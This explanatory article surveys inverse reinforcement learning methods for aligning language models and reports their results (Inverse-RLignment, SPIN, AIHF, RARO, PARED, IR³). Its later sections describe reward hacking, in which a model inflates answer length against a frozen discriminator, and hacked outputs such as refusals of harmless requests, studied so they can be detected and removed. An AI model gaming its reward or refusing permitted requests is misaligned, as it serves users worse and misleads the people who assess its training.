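Adversarial IRL can obtain a reward by training a discriminator to tell expert answers from the model's. Sun and van der Schaar use the same reward, log D − log(1 − D), where D is here the estimated probability that an expert wrote the answer. For a perfect discriminator, this equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of giving that answer divided by the model's.

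The discriminator may learn to recognise who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. A human's typing errors or a model's frequent phrases could be enough to separate the two sets perfectly. As Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal explain in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), Sun and van der Schaar tried to reduce this risk in their 2024 system, Inverse-RLignment. They fine-tuned a model on the demonstrations, then used its answers as the good examples and the same model's answers from before fine-tuning as the bad ones. They used the fixed reward to pick the best of several answers, and left repeated training of the discriminator and policy for later work.

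### Alternating between the reward and the policy

A fixed reward becomes out of date as the model changes. Zeng and colleagues describe a method that keeps updating it:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the demonstration set.
2. The reward model trains on pairs, with the expert's answer as the winner and the model's as the loser.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the model on the new reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
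4. The process repeats with the new model's answers.

With a logistic loss, step 2 is ordinary Bradley–Terry training, except that no one has to choose between answers. The method assumes that the expert's answer is always better. This is reasonable early in training, but the labels become less reliable as the model approaches or overtakes the expert.

Self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, is a simpler version that drops the separate reward model. It uses the same trick as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

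r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] − β log [π(y′ | x) / π₀(y′ | x)]

Z(x) cancels because both answers have the same prompt. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy directly. SPIN uses the same approach, with expert answers as the preferred ones and answers from the previous version of the model as the rejected ones.

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues compared these methods on UltraChat, a large collection of AI-generated conversations. They started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been fine-tuned on UltraChat, so any improvement was beyond what fine-tuning had achieved. The scores are from MT-Bench, a test with 80 two-turn questions marked out of 10:

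| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| Self-play, one round | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Self-play, two rounds | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, one round | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, two rounds | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

IRL and self-play both learned something from the demonstrations that fine-tuning had missed. After one round their scores were 6.16 and 6.33, too close to separate with only 80 questions. In the second round IRL improved again, while self-play fell far below the starting model. A drop that large looks like a breakdown in training, so it is poor evidence of what well-tuned self-play can do. IRL needs more memory and computing because it trains a separate reward model and generates new answers during reinforcement learning.

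### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

Since step 2 already uses the Bradley–Terry loss, adding real preferences is easy. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which Zeng and colleagues describe, trains one reward on

γ × (loss on expert-versus-model pairs) + α × (loss on human preference pairs)

and alternates this with policy updates. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary RLHF. Each source can then compensate for gaps in the other, for instance when there are far more demonstrations than preferences.

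Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraChat demonstrations and UltraFeedback, a set of preferences labelled by GPT-4. It scored 72.6% on RewardBench, compared with 71.2% for a reward model trained on the preferences alone. The gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell slightly. The combined model also had more training data, so the comparison shows that adding demonstrations is useful, but not that they could replace preferences.

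### Reasoning without an answer checker

Many recent models learned to reason by reinforcement learning with a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an answer is right. Essays and financial analyses have no verifier, though good examples may exist. It is hard to teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on expert answers because they usually leave out the reasoning behind them. The probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to compute that sum. A reward for the final answer avoids the sum because the model can generate any reasoning and only its answer is scored.

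Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, first considered a critic that reads one answer and decides whether the expert or the model wrote it. Like GAIL's discriminator, such a critic is reduced to guessing as the model improves. Their method, RARO, shows the critic both answers and allows a tie:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. The critic receives this answer and the expert's, without being told which is which. It reasons about them, then picks the expert's or declares a tie.
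3. The critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer. The model earns 1 if the critic picks the model's answer by mistake. Each earns a smaller reward for a tie.
4. Reinforcement learning updates both. A single language model plays the two roles, and the critic also practises on old pairs so that it doesn't forget how to judge them.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), DeepMath (a set of difficult mathematics problems), and poetry. For poetry, the figures show how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

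| Method | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Best other method without a verifier | 40.4% | 49.3% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO nearly matched training with a verifier, and the model learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack. Fine-tuning on DeepMath answers didn't improve the 7-billion-parameter model.

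The mathematics results may make RARO look better than it is. When a problem has one right answer, the critic can compare the two final answers and call a tie if they match, which is close to checking against an answer key. But the trained critic was also useful without an expert's answer. Cai and colleagues had it judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the model's own DeepMath answers, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. Poetry is a better test of the intended use. RARO's poems did much better than those from fine-tuning but still lost to the experts' poems most of the time, and an AI model was the only judge.

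The method also depends on the critic's reasoning, the side-by-side comparison and the old pairs. On DeepMath with the smallest model, removing any one of them reduced accuracy to between 35% and 37%, slightly below the best competing method.

### PARED: a reward with eight features

RARO's critic is a language model, so it is hard to tell what it rewards. In July 2026, Wiliński and colleagues tested a much simpler reward called PARED. It describes each answer with eight numbers: two ratings from another language model, Gemma 3 27B, for helpfulness and harmlessness, five numbers for the topic, and one for the length. A logistic discriminator learns to separate expert answers from the trained model's using these features, their squares and their products. It has 44 weights, which a person can inspect. The reward is log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an answer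 came from the expert.

The discriminator can do no better than chance when both sets of answers have the same averages for all 44 quantities. PARED is therefore close to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, with squares and products added. As the model trains, PARED keeps refitting the discriminator to the model's recent answers.

For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. A single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, learned to answer both audiences, with a separate reward for each. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties and left them out of the win rates.

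| Training | Win rate, 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate, 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| DPO | 46.9% | – |
| Average of the two ratings as the reward | 72.4% | – |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then the average rating | 73.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, fine-tuning alone did better than PARED alone, and using both was best. With 500, PARED did better than fine-tuning, and fine-tuning before PARED added almost nothing. PARED's advantage over DPO is less certain, because the 95% intervals for their win rates overlap (83.0% to 88.2% for PARED and 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO) and don't include the variation between training runs. The researchers also compared each model with the starting model, not with the other.

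The average rating, which comes from another model, is an important comparison because it uses no demonstrations. Adding it after fine-tuning made the Qwen model worse, so the demonstrations seem to have taught PARED a better way to combine the features. With Gemma 3 4B, however, the average rating was more useful than what PARED had learned from the demonstrations. Fine-tuning alone gave a win rate of 50.1%, adding PARED raised it to 61.8%, and adding the average rating raised it to 75.9%.

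PARED also helped in a test that used Qwen, general prompts from UltraFeedback, and demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2. It won 71.7% of comparisons without fine-tuning and 66.6% after fine-tuning, while fine-tuning alone won 56.1%.

It isn't clear that the gains came from imitating the experts more closely. In the main experiment, a measure of the distance between the fine-tuned model's features and the experts' rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during PARED training, even as the judged quality improved. Wiliński and colleagues also checked whether the discriminator was detecting which model wrote an answer. They measured how often it ranked a random expert answer above a random answer from the other set, where 50% is chance. The rate was about 87% when the other answers came from a different model, but 68% when GPT-5.1 had written both sets and only the instructions differed, so much of the apparent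 difference in quality was a difference between models.

This may help explain why PARED was less useful for choosing among answers from one model. When PARED picked the best of 16 answers, the judge preferred its choice to a random one 58.2% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues suggest another reason: the 16 answers were often very similar.

The study is a weak test of whether demonstrations can replace human preference labels, because none of the models it compared had trained on such labels during the experiment. The DPO baseline treated demonstrations as the preferred answers and the Qwen model's saved answers as the rejected ones. The demonstrations, ratings and final judgments all came from AI models, which had probably learned from human preferences. PARED may therefore still depend on preference labels that other developers paid for.

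### When the model exploits length

Wiliński and colleagues tested whether refitting the discriminator matters by freezing it after the first fit and training the fine-tuned Qwen model on the fixed reward. The frozen discriminator's weights on length and squared length were positive for both audiences. For adults, these two terms alone make the odds of an answer being classified as an expert's about ten times as high at 1,480 tokens as at 574.

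The model learned to exploit this. The average length of its answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator ranked the model's answers above the experts' more than 90% of the time, but the win rate against the starting model was 58.1%, below the 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. With refitting, the average length reached only 648 tokens and the win rate was 85.8%.

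Removing length from the features worked almost as well. The frozen reward then gave a win rate of 83.7%, and refitting gave 84.6%. So refitting mattered mainly when the reward contained a feature that was easy to exploit. The small set of features made the problem easy to diagnose, but someone still had to think of measuring length. Wiliński and colleagues describe a similar failure in a concurrent project by Damani and colleagues, where discriminators that read whole stories exploited length and made training unstable. Giving the discriminators summarised features helped.

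### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

IRL can also be turned on a finished language model, to infer which reward would explain how training changed it. This is easier in one respect than inferring a person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty was that nobody knows how people turn their wants into actions. For a model trained by RLHF, the training method is known. If training reached the optimum, the formula for the best policy gives

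r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Anyone who can read the model's probabilities before and after training can therefore calculate the reward, up to its scale and a constant for each prompt. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and many companies show outsiders only the answers.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward from language models' answers. They trained Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then fitted a new reward to score the trained model's non-toxic answers above the original model's toxic ones, doubling the penalty for pairs ranked in the wrong order.

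In a simple test with sentences such as "The {person} is {adjective}", the recovered reward identified 90% of the target class with 75% precision, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. For the main experiments, the paper's summary reports up to 85% accuracy at predicting human judgments, while one of its figures reports 88.5% for the larger model. On toxicity tests, new models trained on the recovered rewards did as well as before or better.

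These results are weaker evidence of reward recovery than they seem. The researchers chose the training pairs by toxicity, so the data already singled out toxicity as the feature to learn. The recovered reward is a good toxicity classifier, but it classified toxic text slightly better than the reward used in training, and a faithful copy would have made the same mistakes as that reward.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a method that doesn't require sorting the answers first. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and several from the original, and trains a reward to pick out the trained model's answer. The probability of picking answer i is

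exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ))

Z(x) cancels here too. The recovered reward had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward in every setting tested. New models trained on the recovered reward won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original trained model, so they were about as good as the original.

Beigi and colleagues then looked for signs of reward hacking. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. This let them split the recovered reward into a sum of contributions from these features. They counted a feature as suspicious if it raised the reward on known examples of hacking by at least two standard deviations more than usual. Using the suspicious features, they identified hacked answers, such as needlessly long ones and refusals of harmless requests,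 with over 90% precision. Retraining without those features, or with a penalty on them, reduced the hacking and kept the models' other abilities within 3% of their original level.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could produce the same model, and aim only to find one that explains the change in behaviour. A good explanation does not prove that the model represents such a reward internally. Their search for hacking also starts from examples people have already recognised, so it is better suited to tracing a known fault than to discovering a new one.
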